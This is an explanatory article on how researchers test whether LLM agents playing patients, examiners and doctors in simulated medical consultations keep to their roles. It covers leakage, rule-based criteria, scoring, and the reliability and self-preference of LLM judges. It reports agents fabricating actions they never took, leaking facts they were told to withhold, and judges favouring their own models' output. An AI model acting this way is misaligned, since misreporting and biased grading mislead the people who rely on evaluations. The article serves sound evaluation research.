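# Whether LLM agents keep to their assigned roles: testing simulated patients, examiners and doctors

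## Simulated consultations and the part each agent plays

A simulated consultation is a test of medical AI in which large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, act out a visit to the doctor. Each model that plays a part is called an agent. One agent plays the patient, and another reports the findings of examinations and laboratory tests. The model under test plays the doctor, who must diagnose the patient by asking questions and ordering tests. Each agent works from written instructions, called its role specification, that set out what it knows, what it may say or do, and what it must do.

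Researchers use the doctor agent's score to measure how well a model takes a history and reaches a diagnosis. The score measures this only if the other agents keep to their roles. A patient agent that names the disease in its first sentence gives away the diagnosis, and a laboratory agent that returns results nobody ordered takes over part of the doctor's job of choosing tests.

### From exam questions to conversation

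The older way to test medical AI is with exam questions. MedQA, a widely used collection, takes its multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. In April 2026 the top score on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) was 96.52 per cent, which leaves little room for improvement. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks language models, no longer runs the test on new releases.

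An exam question also leaves out a large part of a doctor's job. It gives the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph, and its writer has already chosen which facts matter. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for patients with several diseases at once, therefore criticizes such questions for mainly measuring how well a model retrieves stored knowledge.

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) was one of the early alternatives. In it, a doctor agent interviews a patient agent and orders measurements from a third agent before making a diagnosis. *AI Hospital* (Fan and colleagues, 2024) simulated consultations in Chinese from 506 cases. AgentClinic is still used in *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks.

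Schmidgall and colleagues turned MedQA questions into consultations and found that a model's exam accuracy only weakly predicted its accuracy as a doctor agent. When they limited GPT-4 to 10 exchanges instead of 20, its accuracy fell from 52 to 25 per cent, most likely because it had not gathered enough information.

The cleanest comparison comes from *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote 1,387 exam cases as structured records with 24 fields. Fifteen models first diagnosed from the complete record, then interviewed a patient agent that answered from the same record. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower with the interview, and GPT-4o fell from 67 per cent to 32. The doctor agents' questions were nearly all relevant, but they brought out only 10 to 37 per cent of the fields. There are two reasons to be careful with the size of the drop. Many of the models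 are well behind the current best, and the set-up has no separate agent for test results. Any finding missing from the doctor's short opening note therefore has to come from the patient, which may make the interview harder than a real one.

In a looser comparison, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 90 per cent on MedQA but 41 per cent on the first turn of real patients' threads from an online medical forum. A first turn involves no interviewing, so the gap does not isolate skill at asking questions and may reflect how real patients write and how strictly the benchmark marks answers.

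### Standardised patients and the OSCE

In the 1960s the American neurologist Howard Barrows developed a way of examining medical students using people who acted out typical neurological syndromes. These people were originally called "programmed patients", according to *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a position paper from the German Association for Medical Education. In exams they are now usually called standardised patients, and they are trained to portray a set case in the same way for every student or doctor. *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)* (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017) defines standardisation as consistency and accuracy of behaviour, both within one person's performance and between people who play the same role. High-stakes exams need the most standardisation because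 every candidate should get an equal chance. Performers may respond more freely in teaching, where comparing students matters less.

The objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, made these performers a fixture. Traditional finals gave each student one long case and a few short ones, and Rangiah (2026) notes in *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* that performance with one patient predicted performance with the next poorly. Gleeson (2026), who helped devise the OSCE, calls this problem the "luck of the draw" in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Glasgow published a preliminary version in 1975. The first exam called an OSCE took place in Dundee in June 1977, when over 100 final-year students went through 20 stations in a morning while examiners filled in checklists. In a modern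 OSCE, each station lasts 5 to 15 minutes, and a trained assessor marks the candidate on a checklist or a rating scale.

Miller's pyramid divides clinical competence into four levels. Written papers test the lower two, "knows" and "knows how". Educators place the OSCE at the third, "shows how", and the fourth, "does", is work with real patients. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the pyramid to AI in *MedQA-CS*. They built a test of "shows how" from 44 cases in the style of the American clinical skills exam, because multiple-choice benchmarks test only the lower two levels.

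Simulated consultations adopt the OSCE's fixed case, its performer and often its mark sheet, but they tend to omit the rehearsal. Lewis and colleagues expect trainers to prepare human performers through repeated practice and targeted feedback, while a patient agent typically gets a page of instructions.

### One consultation, step by step

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, describe the loop that most of these systems share in some form. ClinDEF starts by making a patient. The program draws a disease from a database that links diseases to symptoms, fetches an encyclopaedia passage about it, and has a language model write a person who could have it. The result is a case profile,

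C = (d, T_d, P_info, S_d),

where d is the disease, T_d the passage, P_info the patient's personal details and S_d the symptoms. Because the program writes cases afresh for each evaluation, a model cannot have memorised them from its training data.

One sample profile describes a 35-year-old homemaker who bled dangerously after giving birth. She takes replacement hormones, is always tired, keeps gaining weight, has no periods, gets occasional headaches and could not breastfeed. A scan shows a small, uneven pituitary gland, which suggests either a tumour or damage from loss of blood supply.

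The patient agent speaks first. Its instructions allow one or two main symptoms in everyday words, with no disease name and everything else held back, so this woman might say that she is exhausted and putting on weight. From then on the doctor agent takes one action per turn:

- **Ask:** it puts a question, and the patient agent answers.
- **Test:** it requests a physical examination, a laboratory test or a scan, and the examiner agent returns a report.
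- **Diagnose:** it names one disease, and the consultation ends.

After each exchange, the program adds the action and the reply to the history, and the doctor chooses its next move using only that history. If the doctor hasn't named a disease after 15 turns, it fails the case.

The woman's fatigue and weight gain fit many common conditions, including an underactive thyroid. A doctor who asks about pregnancies learns about the bleeding. A doctor who orders thyroid tests learns only that one hormone is low and two are normal, because ClinDEF's examiner reports numbers only as normal, elevated or reduced. Each reply affects which questions are worth asking next, and a doctor who never asks about childbirth may never consider the pituitary.

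Tang and colleagues ran 15 models as doctors, with GPT-5 playing both the patient and the examiner. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, naming the right disease in 73 per cent of cases and taking between six and seven turns on average. The least accurate model was right in 48 per cent of cases. No model scored above 3.8 out of 10 for the completeness of the patient history it took.

### Who knows what

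These simulations depend on the doctor agent knowing less than the other agents. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) calls this the "asymmetric information structure" of a consultation, in which the simulated patient has the complete case record and the system under test has none of it. If the doctor agent is given that record, the test becomes an exam question again. Leakage is any route by which the doctor agent receives information that, in its role, it should have had to obtain through the consultation or should never see.

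Designers use different rules to control how the doctor obtains facts. In *MedConsultBench* (2026), a piece of evidence should be revealed only when the doctor asks a clinically compatible type of question. The patient in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) may use at most two facts per answer, however broad the question.

The papers also disagree about how much the patient should know. ClinDEF's instructions describe a disease to the patient agent and tell it to believe firmly that it has that disease. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ClinVerse*, object to giving one model the complete record, because a leading question may then draw out the diagnosis. They split the patient in two. One part talks to the doctor and has only the information a patient could report, while the other has the full record and never interacts with the doctor. In *CP-Env*, a hospital simulation by Zhu, Huang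 and colleagues (2025), patients know their symptoms and history, but test results become available only after a physician has ordered the tests.

| Part | AgentClinic | ClinDEF | ClinVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor agent | An objective for the visit | The opening complaint and the conversation so far | The opening complaint and a few initial facts |
| Patient agent | History and symptoms | A description of the disease | Only what a patient could report |
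| Agent that returns results | Examination findings | A description of the disease and the patient's details | The full record, by way of the hidden half of the patient |
| Marking | The correct diagnosis | The true disease and the transcript | The true diagnosis and a log of what came out |

The choice matters because a patient agent that knows its diagnosis may reveal it despite instructions. ClinDEF's patient knows its disease and is told not to name it; a clinicians' audit found that it seldom did so. ClinVerse's talking patient is not given the diagnosis, so it could at worst guess. Human role-players work under similar limits. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients without seeing the scoring key, using a role sheet that listed what to share freely and what to reveal only when asked or once they trusted the interviewer.

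### Two jobs called "examiner"

The examiner agent in ClinDEF returns laboratory reports, whereas the examiner in a human OSCE gives marks. Separate names for the two jobs help avoid confusion.

A results examiner takes part in the consultation, returning physical findings and test results on request, so it needs access to the findings. Schmidgall and colleagues call theirs a measurement agent, *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* has a "reporter", and Chen and colleagues have a laboratory physician. Whether the examiner also needs the diagnosis depends on what happens when a doctor orders a test that the case record lacks. ClinDEF's examiner makes up a plausible result, so it has to know the disease. The reporter in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* returns stored results word for word, and because no language model composes the reply, it cannot add invented details.

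A scoring examiner marks the doctor's performance against a mark sheet or a correct answer, and sends the doctor no messages during the consultation. AgentClinic's moderator judges whether the doctor's diagnosis is the same disease as the correct one. ClinVerse scores the doctor using fixed rules. ClinDEF uses five other language models, called LLM judges, to mark each transcript under seven OSCE-inspired headings. None of the five is among the doctors being tested.

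One person can play a part in a consultation and also score it. Yao and colleagues describe how the examiner did both in the clinical skills part of the American licensing exam, since discontinued, playing the patient and scoring the student. Anyone auditing a benchmark still needs to check the two jobs separately, because their errors have different effects. A wrong laboratory result changes what the doctor sees and therefore the rest of the consultation, whereas a wrong mark leaves the consultation unchanged and can be corrected by marking the transcript again.

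### Keeping the part, seeming real, being good at medicine

Role adherence is how closely an agent follows its role specification, whether or not it seems human. Realism is how closely the agent behaves like real people in that position. Medical skill is separate from both and concerns the doctor agent.

An agent can fail at following its rules, sounding realistic or doing its job well while succeeding at the other two. For example, a ClinDEF patient may answer only the current question. If the doctor asks a patient with a pituitary disorder whether she gets headaches, and she adds that her periods have stopped and that she never managed to breastfeed, she has broken her role, even though many real patients talk that way. If she instead answers every question with one flat, correct clause and never hesitates or wanders, she follows the rules but doesn't sound like a real patient. A doctor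 agent can take one action per turn, ask everything on the mark sheet and sound like a considerate physician, but still make the wrong diagnosis.

Some researchers measure role adherence separately from other qualities. In the audit for *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 simulated consultations. They judged whether each patient turn agreed with the source record and whether a real patient could plausibly have said it. They also judged whether the patient kept to the assigned persona over the whole dialogue. The scoring prompt in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) includes a separate score from 1 to 5 for the doctor's role adherence. This score covers criteria such as respecting the given clinical context and attempting nothing impossible in a spoken consultation, but not whether the diagnosis was right.

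When people play patients in exams, the gap between the person and the part can have odd results. *'Why didn't they see my scars?'* takes its title from a woman who played a patient in an OSCE and had two abdominal scars, each over 10 centimetres long. One student after another examined her and reported no scars. They may not have looked, or they may have been describing the fictional patient rather than her.

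Adherence and realism can also conflict. Rangiah describes an ongoing tension in OSCE design between standardising a station, which makes scores reliable, and making it authentic. A rule such as "answer only the question asked" makes doctors easier to compare but the consultation somewhat less lifelike, which may well be worthwhile for a benchmark.

### Whose lapse it is

If the doctor agent never asks about allergies when the mark sheet requires it, that is usually a finding about the model under test, which is what the benchmark is meant to produce. If the patient agent volunteers its whole history, the fault is in the test. This reveals little about the doctor agent, but it makes the doctor agent's score suspect.

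Tang and colleagues write that tying every reply in ClinDEF to the case profile "guarantees" that reasoning errors come from the doctor and not from noise in the environment. This is hard to accept as stated, because the patient is instructed to improvise when its information does not match the question, and the examiner is instructed to fill gaps from its medical knowledge. The improvised answers may be sensible, but somebody has to check them.

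The division has exceptions. When Mohamed and colleagues were choosing a patient agent, they kept the doctor fixed and compared three models as the patient, so the patient was the model under test and its lapses were the findings. In an ordinary run, another agent's error can also be counted against the doctor. A patient that wrongly denies a symptom may lead a competent doctor to the wrong disease, and the accuracy score will count this as an ordinary misdiagnosis. Finding the cause requires comparing the patient's answers with the case record.

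## Writing a role as rules and checking whether they were kept

To check whether a patient agent kept to its role, we first need to define what counts as breaking it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) offers a broad definition in MAST, its taxonomy of failures in teams of language models. One category, "disobey role specification", covers an agent that does not keep to the responsibilities and limits of its assigned role and may end up acting like a different agent. For example, in ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, the chief product officer sometimes takes decisions that belong to the chief executive. The category had a prevalence of only 1.5 per cent in 1,642 logged runs.

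The low figure is poor evidence that simulated patients stay in role. MAST describes agents that cooperate on a task, so it counts withholding information from a teammate as a failure, whereas a patient agent has to withhold information for the test to work. The percentages are also uncertain. Cemri and colleagues' LLM annotator had a recall of 0.77, so it missed about a quarter of the failures. *Maat* (2026), a system that checks agents' hand-overs against fixed contracts, leaves MAST's frequencies out of its comparison because the latest revision no longer matched the numbers in its drafts.

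In any case, nobody can apply the definition to a transcript without a list of the responsibilities and limits in question.

### Five kinds of rule

The rules in the instructions for a simulated consultation mostly cover five things: what an agent knows, when it may disclose it, what it must not do, what it must do, and what manner it must keep.

In an invented case, a 46-year-old bus driver has been short of breath for two days because of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. His right side hurts when he breathes in, and his left calf has been swollen since a ten-hour flight last week. He injects testosterone that he buys online, which may raise the risk of clots, and he once got hives from contrast dye used for a scan. The case record includes his pulse, his oxygen level, a blood test and a contrast CT scan that shows the clot. It has no heart tracing.

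| Kind of rule | Patient agent | Results examiner | Doctor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows his symptoms and history, but no test results and no diagnosis | Knows every recorded finding, but not the diagnosis | Knows only his age, sex and opening complaint |
| Disclosure | Mentions the testosterone only if the doctor asks about medicines bought without a prescription | Returns a result only after the doctor orders that test | Names a diagnosis only in the final turn |
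| Forbidden acts | Invents no symptoms and suggests no diagnosis | Interprets nothing and recommends no further test | Claims no finding that the examiner has not returned |
| Required acts | Confirms the swollen calf if asked about his legs | Replies "not available" if the doctor orders a heart tracing | Asks about allergies before ordering the CT scan |
| Manner | Everyday words, at most two sentences per reply | Numbers with units, no commentary | One question per turn, in words the patient can follow |

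An auditor can check the knowledge rules before the consultation starts by reading each agent's prompt. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) gives the diagnosis to a separate checking step but never to the model that writes the patient's replies. The model playing the bus driver could still infer his diagnosis from the long flight and the swollen calf, so the table also forbids him to suggest one.

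Checking the other rules requires a transcript, and how much of it a reader needs depends on the rule. One sentence is enough to prove that the patient invented a symptom. For a disclosure rule, the order of the turns matters. The bus driver may talk about testosterone in turn nine, after the right question, but he breaks his role if he says the same thing in turn two, before that question. To show that the doctor agent skipped the allergy question, a reader has to read every turn before the scan.

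Manner is the hardest part of a role to write as rules that can be checked. A limit on the number of sentences is easy to check, but two careful readers may disagree about whether "palpitations" is an everyday word, and almost any reply would satisfy an instruction to "be anxious".

Even a fairly precise rule leaves some cases unclear. The rule on testosterone mentions medicines bought without a prescription, but the doctor might just ask, "Do you take any medicines?" The question "Is there anything else I should know?" is even harder to judge, because it could justify revealing the whole history or none of it. If the person writing the role doesn't decide such cases, whoever marks the transcripts will have to, and may decide them differently from one transcript to the next.

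### From instructions to criteria

The most explicit procedure for turning a role into a test comes from research on customer service. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) examines language models that play customers who have a faulty phone or need to change a flight. Like a patient agent, the simulated customer has private instructions and must let another agent draw out the facts.

Claude Opus 4.8 writes four to eight criteria for each task, based on the customer's private instructions, the general guidelines for simulated customers, the list of actions the customer can take and one sample conversation. The sample is only there to show what kind of situation can come up, and the instructions determine what is correct.

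Every criterion must cite an exact passage of the instructions, be falsifiable (some possible transcript would show it to be false), and concern only the patient's conduct. An acceptable criterion for the bus driver is "The patient does not mention testosterone before the doctor asks about medicines bought without a prescription." "The patient communicates naturally" fails because no line of his instructions says so and no particular sentence would refute it. "The doctor finds out about the testosterone" can be false, but it fails because it also depends on the doctor's questions.

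A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviews each task's set of criteria using nine checks, including checks for criteria that no customer could satisfy and for pairs that test the same thing. The final set has 2,141 criteria for 375 tasks, an average of 5.7 per task. Claude Opus 4.8 grades the conversations one criterion at a time and is not told which model played the customer.

The requirement to cite a span of the instructions is the most useful part for medical simulations, because it stops a grader from marking a patient agent down for breaking a rule it was never given. However, the criteria can't cover anything the instructions leave out. If a role sheet doesn't forbid guessing the diagnosis, no criterion can penalize the agent for doing so.

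Jain and Sandhu group the criteria into four types of failure. The most common is premature disclosure, which breaks a guideline given to every simulated customer: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it." One customer broke it by opening the conversation with his name and phone number. The second type is failure of groundedness, which a medical audit would call fabrication. For example, a customer said he was switching off airplane mode, but the log contained no such action and the phone stayed in airplane mode. Goal deviation covers stopping too early or accepting an outcome that the customer's instructions rule out. Missed information covers withholding a fact the agent has asked for or skipping a requested action.

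None of the four families covers manner. This seems deliberate, since Jain and Sandhu set out to score compliance with stated rules rather than preferences about style.

### One lapse fails the episode

Their headline number, the User Fidelity Score (UFS), is the share of episodes in which every applicable criterion passes. If episode i has m applicable criteria c_i1 to c_im, its score is

f_i = 1[c_i1 passes] × 1[c_i2 passes] × … × 1[c_im passes],

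where each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One failure therefore makes the whole product 0. Over N episodes,

UFS = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N) / N.

An average pass rate can differ widely from the UFS. Suppose the bus driver's role has six criteria, and one patient agent keeps five of them in every consultation but always mentions the testosterone without being asked. Its average pass rate is 83 per cent and its UFS is zero. Another agent breaks all six criteria in one consultation out of six and keeps them all in the rest. Its average pass rate and UFS are both 83 per cent. The second agent is far better for a benchmark, because five in six of its consultations are fit to use and the bad one is easy to spot.

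The all-or-nothing score penalizes a third sentence in a reply as heavily as a leaked diagnosis. It also tends to fall as the rubric gets longer, so scores from benchmarks with rubrics of different lengths are not comparable. And it can combine unrelated abilities. In UserProxyBench, a model's score on the disclosure criteria had almost no correlation (0.07) with its score on the other criteria. Jain and Sandhu therefore recommend reading the score together with a breakdown by type of failure.

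Scores from 1 to 5, like the one for the doctor's role adherence in the French OSCE system, are easy to collect but hard to interpret. In *PatientHub*, Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) ran several psychotherapy patient simulators under one protocol, with 50 personas each. With a cooperative therapist, the simulators' average scores for factual consistency were all between 3.72 and 3.94. A reader can't tell from these averages how many of the 50 sessions contained a false statement, or whether the judge deducted a point for one serious contradiction or for a vague sense that something was wrong.

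### How small lapse rates add up

A patient agent that keeps each of six criteria in 97 per cent of consultations sounds dependable. If the lapses are independent of one another, however, the share of consultations without any lapse is

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83,

so about one in six contains at least one. With twelve such criteria, the clean share falls to 69 per cent.

Lapses add up over turns in the same way. An agent that lapses in 1 per cent of its turns completes a 15-turn dialogue without a lapse with probability 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, so about 14 per cent of its dialogues contain at least one. To reduce that share to 5 per cent, the agent could lapse only about once in 300 turns.

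Real lapses are probably not independent. A model that has misread its disclosure rule will tend to break it repeatedly in the same consultation, and when lapses cluster like this, more consultations have none. If six criteria are each met in 97 per cent of consultations, the share with no lapses could range from 82 per cent, if no two criteria are ever broken in the same consultation, to 97 per cent, if all six are always broken together. Assuming independence gives about 83 per cent, close to the lowest possible figure.

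The example is close to what current models achieve. The best simulated customer in UserProxyBench had a UFS of 0.86. With 5.7 criteria per task, that corresponds to a pass rate of between 97 and 98 per cent for each criterion, assuming independence. A claim of "97 per cent adherence" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says whether the figure is per rule, per turn or per dialogue.

### Logs, judges, clinicians and probes

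A short program can check a rule about recorded actions. For example, the results examiner may return only what the doctor ordered, so the program compares the orders with the returned results and flags anything extra. *VeriDx* (2026), which makes a model order tests before it sees their results, puts this rule in a prompt that tells a model to extract "only the results that correspond to the ordered tests". The comparison is still needed afterwards because the model extracting the results can also make mistakes.

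Logs can also reveal errors that a judge missed. In 658 of the telecom conversations, Jain and Sandhu compared the customer's recorded actions with those the answer key required. A required action was missing in 54 conversations, yet 23 of these passed every applicable criterion. In 20, the judge passed a criterion that bore directly on the missing action. The customer may not be at fault in some of the 54, because the agent might never have asked for the action. Even so, a judge that reads only what the customer claims to have done can easily overlook a missing action.

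Searching the text for fixed words is less dependable. A search for "pulmonary embolism" in the bus driver's replies would catch the most obvious leak but miss "a clot on my lung". Matching his words against the case record can also reject replies that are consistent with it. Mansouri and colleagues point out that a simple string matcher would reject "my chest feels heavy" from a patient whose record lists chest pain.

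Their alternative checks each medical claim separately. A language model splits each reply into single claims and discards the hesitation and small talk. For each claim, the program fetches the five closest entries from an index built on the Unified Medical Language System, a large American database of medical terms that also records facts such as which condition a drug treats. The model then compares the claim with those entries and with the patient's full record. For example, "I take my blood pressure pill" passes if the patient takes such a drug, and "I take my diabetes pill" fails if he has no diabetes. On 200 claims labelled by experts, about two fifths of them fabricated, the checker found 90 per cent of the fabrications, and 93 per cent of the claims it flagged were fabricated.

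Checking rules about meaning usually requires a reader, and LLM judges are the cheapest. Sabour and colleagues allow four kinds of verdict: pass or fail, a score from 1 to 5, a label such as "good" or "bad", and an extract of the offending words. The extract is the most useful for an audit because a person can look up the quoted line. In one of the profiles behind their simulated patients, the judge found a woman who coped by seeking out friends according to one field and isolated herself according to another.

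The wording of the judge's question limits what the judge can find. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reproduces the leakage test of DiagGym, a training environment for diagnostic agents. In this test, a model decides whether a case summary directly contains the name of the diagnosis or the diagnostic result. A summary saying that the bus driver went home on blood thinners would probably pass, even though that detail strongly suggests the diagnosis.

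A clinician's audit can have the same limit. In the audit of ClinDEF, five clinicians each read the same 200 simulated cases. Tang and colleagues report that 99 per cent showed no leakage and 93.5 per cent were clinically coherent. They defined leakage as the patient or examiner directly disclosing the confirmed diagnosis before the doctor reached it. A patient who recited her whole history in the first turn would not count as a leak, so the 99 per cent figure does not measure whether patients volunteered information too early. With two leaks in 200 cases, the true rate of leaked diagnoses could plausibly be as high as 3.6 per cent. Clinicians bring knowledge that a program lacks, but they are slow and have to be paid, although the 1,000 readings here cost only $750.

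All of these checks depend on what comes up in the conversation. If no doctor agent asks the bus driver about his legs, nobody learns whether he would have confirmed the swollen calf. To avoid this, an auditor could replace the doctor with a fixed script of probes: an open question, a direct question about each hidden fact, a leading question ("Could this be a clot?"), an order for the missing heart tracing, and an early question repeated near the end. Every agent then gets the same chances to break its role, and the auditor knows the right response to each probe in advance.

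Sabour and colleagues did something similar with a deliberately bad therapist, who was dismissive and lacked empathy. Simulators that had seemed similar now differed clearly in factual consistency. One simulator's score fell from 3.72 to 2.72, while two others fell only from 3.94 to 3.86. The comparison also tested the judge, which gave every simulator a higher score for appropriate resistance, as it should when a patient meets a hostile therapist. Because probes like this put agents under pressure, they may produce much higher lapse rates than ordinary consultations would.

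### When the judge is wrong

An LLM judge can pass a dialogue that contains a lapse or fail one that doesn't. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a reported score. Let θ be the true share of clean dialogues, q₁ the probability that the judge passes a clean dialogue, and q₀ the probability that it fails a dialogue with a lapse. The expected share that it passes is

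p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

This matters most when lapses are rare. If 2 per cent of dialogues contain a leak, and the judge catches 70 per cent of leaks but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean dialogues, then θ = 0.98, q₀ = 0.70 and q₁ = 0.95, which gives p ≈ 0.937. The judge would flag 6.3 per cent of dialogues, about three times the real leak rate, and nearly four fifths of those flags would be false.

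Someone who knows the judge's error rates can turn the equation round:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The error rates have to be estimated from dialogues that people have also labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases, half of each kind, were enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Such a sample is harder to collect for a role audit, because lapses can be rare. At a leak rate of 2 per cent, an auditor would have to read about 5,000 dialogues to find 100 leaks. Planting lapses in transcripts takes less work, but planted lapses may be easier to spot than natural ones.

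The correction fails entirely if the checking system never flags a problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, its automated quality gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model inside the system did write notes about suspected faults in 125, and 114 of the notes described trouble with order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its rubric had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use the rubric anyway and was triggered only by crashes and a few fixed checks.

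This is a reason to write a criterion for every kind of rule before giving transcripts to a judge. Zhang and colleagues also found that the system did worst on defects that show up only across several turns, such as losing track of what the customer had agreed to. Many role lapses are like this. For example, "No, I've never had a reaction to anything" looks fine on its own but contradicts the bus driver's description of hives eight turns earlier.

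A more basic worry is that language models may not recognise which role is speaking. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested this and found that most models did clearly worse than people. Those models are now old, though, and several of the best nearly always had the right speaker among their top two guesses. Consultation transcripts also label their speakers, so this weakness probably matters less for simulated patients than for role-play in general.

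### Agreement when lapses are rare

Researchers usually report how well a judge agrees with people as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each passed and failed cases at random, at their own overall rates. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), people usually call kappa values above 0.8 strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

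When nearly every consultation passes, a single one can change kappa sharply. Two clinicians might read the same 100 consultations and flag two each. If they flag different ones, they agree on 96, but chance alone would produce 96.08 agreements, so kappa is −0.02 and their ratings look worthless. If they flag one consultation in common, kappa rises to 0.49, a middling score.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on rule-breaking by coding agents. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on rules about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two types of violation that rarely occurred. Raw agreement is no better a guide. If 2 per cent of dialogues had a lapse, a judge that passed every dialogue would agree with people 98 per cent of the time. For rare lapses, it is more informative to report how many lapses people found, how many the judge found and how many both found.

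In the VeriSim evaluation, a physician and a nurse read 300 conversations. Their kappa was 0.91 on whether the patient had stayed true to the record, and the LLM judge's average kappa with them was 0.87. Agreement was lower on whether the patient had shown the assigned communication problems, such as poor memory or rambling, with a kappa of 0.83 between the two people and 0.77 between them and the judge. This difference would be expected, since it is easier to check a patient's statements against a written record than to assess manner.

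### Why the judge should be a different model

Language models tend to favour their own output when judging. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models each played the doctor in 200 standardised-patient scenarios, and then all eight ranked the conversations without knowing which model had produced each one. On average, a model ranked its own conversation between 0.53 and 0.62 places higher out of eight than the other judges did. Comparing rankings of the same conversation keeps a model's skill as a doctor from being mistaken for favouritism. Ansari and colleagues had a Mistral model play every patient so that no doctor talked to a model from its own family.

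Judges still favour their own output when the criteria are yes-or-no. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks where a program could check each criterion. On programming problems, most of the twelve judges were more likely to pass their own failed output than that of an unrelated model. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, though it made few errors overall and was the most accurate judge, at 97 per cent. On a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically significant for only two judges. Judges also favoured output from models in their own family.

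In both studies, the models being judged were answering questions, writing code or playing the doctor. No one has yet measured how much a judge favours a patient agent built on the same model, but there is little reason to expect judges to treat patient agents differently. As a precaution, Sabour and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge simulators that mostly ran on GPT-4o. Jain and Sandhu used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and did not test it as a customer, but they did test Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to the same family.

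Mansouri and colleagues used one Llama model both to play the patient and to check the patient's claims. They argue that the checker is effectively independent because it sees the full record, and they report nearly the same results when a Qwen model did both jobs. That doesn't show the checker is independent, because the Qwen model was also checking itself. Their comparison with expert labels is better evidence, because it measures how many fabrications the checker misses.

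Pombal and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Accuracy stayed level or rose.

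## Patients that reveal too much

Simulated patients tend to say too much. In *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios*, Mohta, Sethi and colleagues (2026) identify oversharing and too little variety between patients as the two most common problems with language models that play patients. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a paper on AI agents that carry out psychiatric assessments, also treats unprompted oversharing as a known flaw.

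The reported frequency of leaks depends heavily on what auditors count as a leak. Clinicians found leaks in 1 per cent of ClinDEF's consultations. A Japanese study with a broader definition and a weaker model found 0.6 leaks per interview.

### Five forms of leakage

The bus driver from the previous section, who has a blood clot in his lung, could leak in any of these ways:

- He names the diagnosis. The doctor asks what brings him in, and he says, "I've got a pulmonary embolism."
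- He states a test result that he has no way of knowing. The doctor asks how he feels, and he says, "Not great, and my D-dimer is up." (D-dimer is a substance in the blood that rises when there is a clot.)
- He volunteers a fact. The doctor asks whether he is short of breath, and he says, "Yes, and I inject testosterone that I buy online."
- He recites his record in answer to a broad question. The doctor says, "Tell me more," and he says, "Two days of breathlessness, pain on the right when I breathe in, a swollen left calf since a ten-hour flight, testosterone injections, and hives from contrast dye."
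- He talks like a doctor. The doctor asks where it hurts, and he says, "It's right-sided pleuritic pain, so I'd consider embolism or pneumonia."

The patient should never reveal the diagnosis or the blood result. He should mention the testosterone and the flight only when the doctor asks, so bringing them up earlier is premature disclosure. Medical vocabulary is harder to classify. "Pleuritic" adds no fact to "it hurts when I breathe in", but it points to the lining of the lungs, and making that connection is the doctor's job. If the patient goes on to list possible diseases (a differential diagnosis), he does even more of the doctor's work.

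A reply that counts as a leak in one simulator may be correct in another. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (Liao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) includes a consultation about a lump in the ear that keeps bleeding. The doctor agent recommends a specialist examination and imaging such as a CT scan. The patient replies with the findings of an MRI scan, including thickened tissue in the "cartilaginous segment of the external auditory canal". In ClinDEF this would be a serious leak, because only the examiner may report scans. Liao and colleagues have no separate examiner, so their patient is supposed to report results when the doctor advises a test, although this doctor had not asked for an MRI.

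Designers also disagree about how much a patient should reveal when asked a broad question. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), a patient asked a general question about symptoms may give only the main complaint, without its duration, location or severity. Liao and colleagues' patient asks the doctor to be more specific. ClinDEF's patient must answer only the current question, but that rule doesn't specify how long the answer to "Tell me more" should be. An auditor therefore needs the role specification before counting a long list of symptoms as a leak.

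### Why patient agents leak

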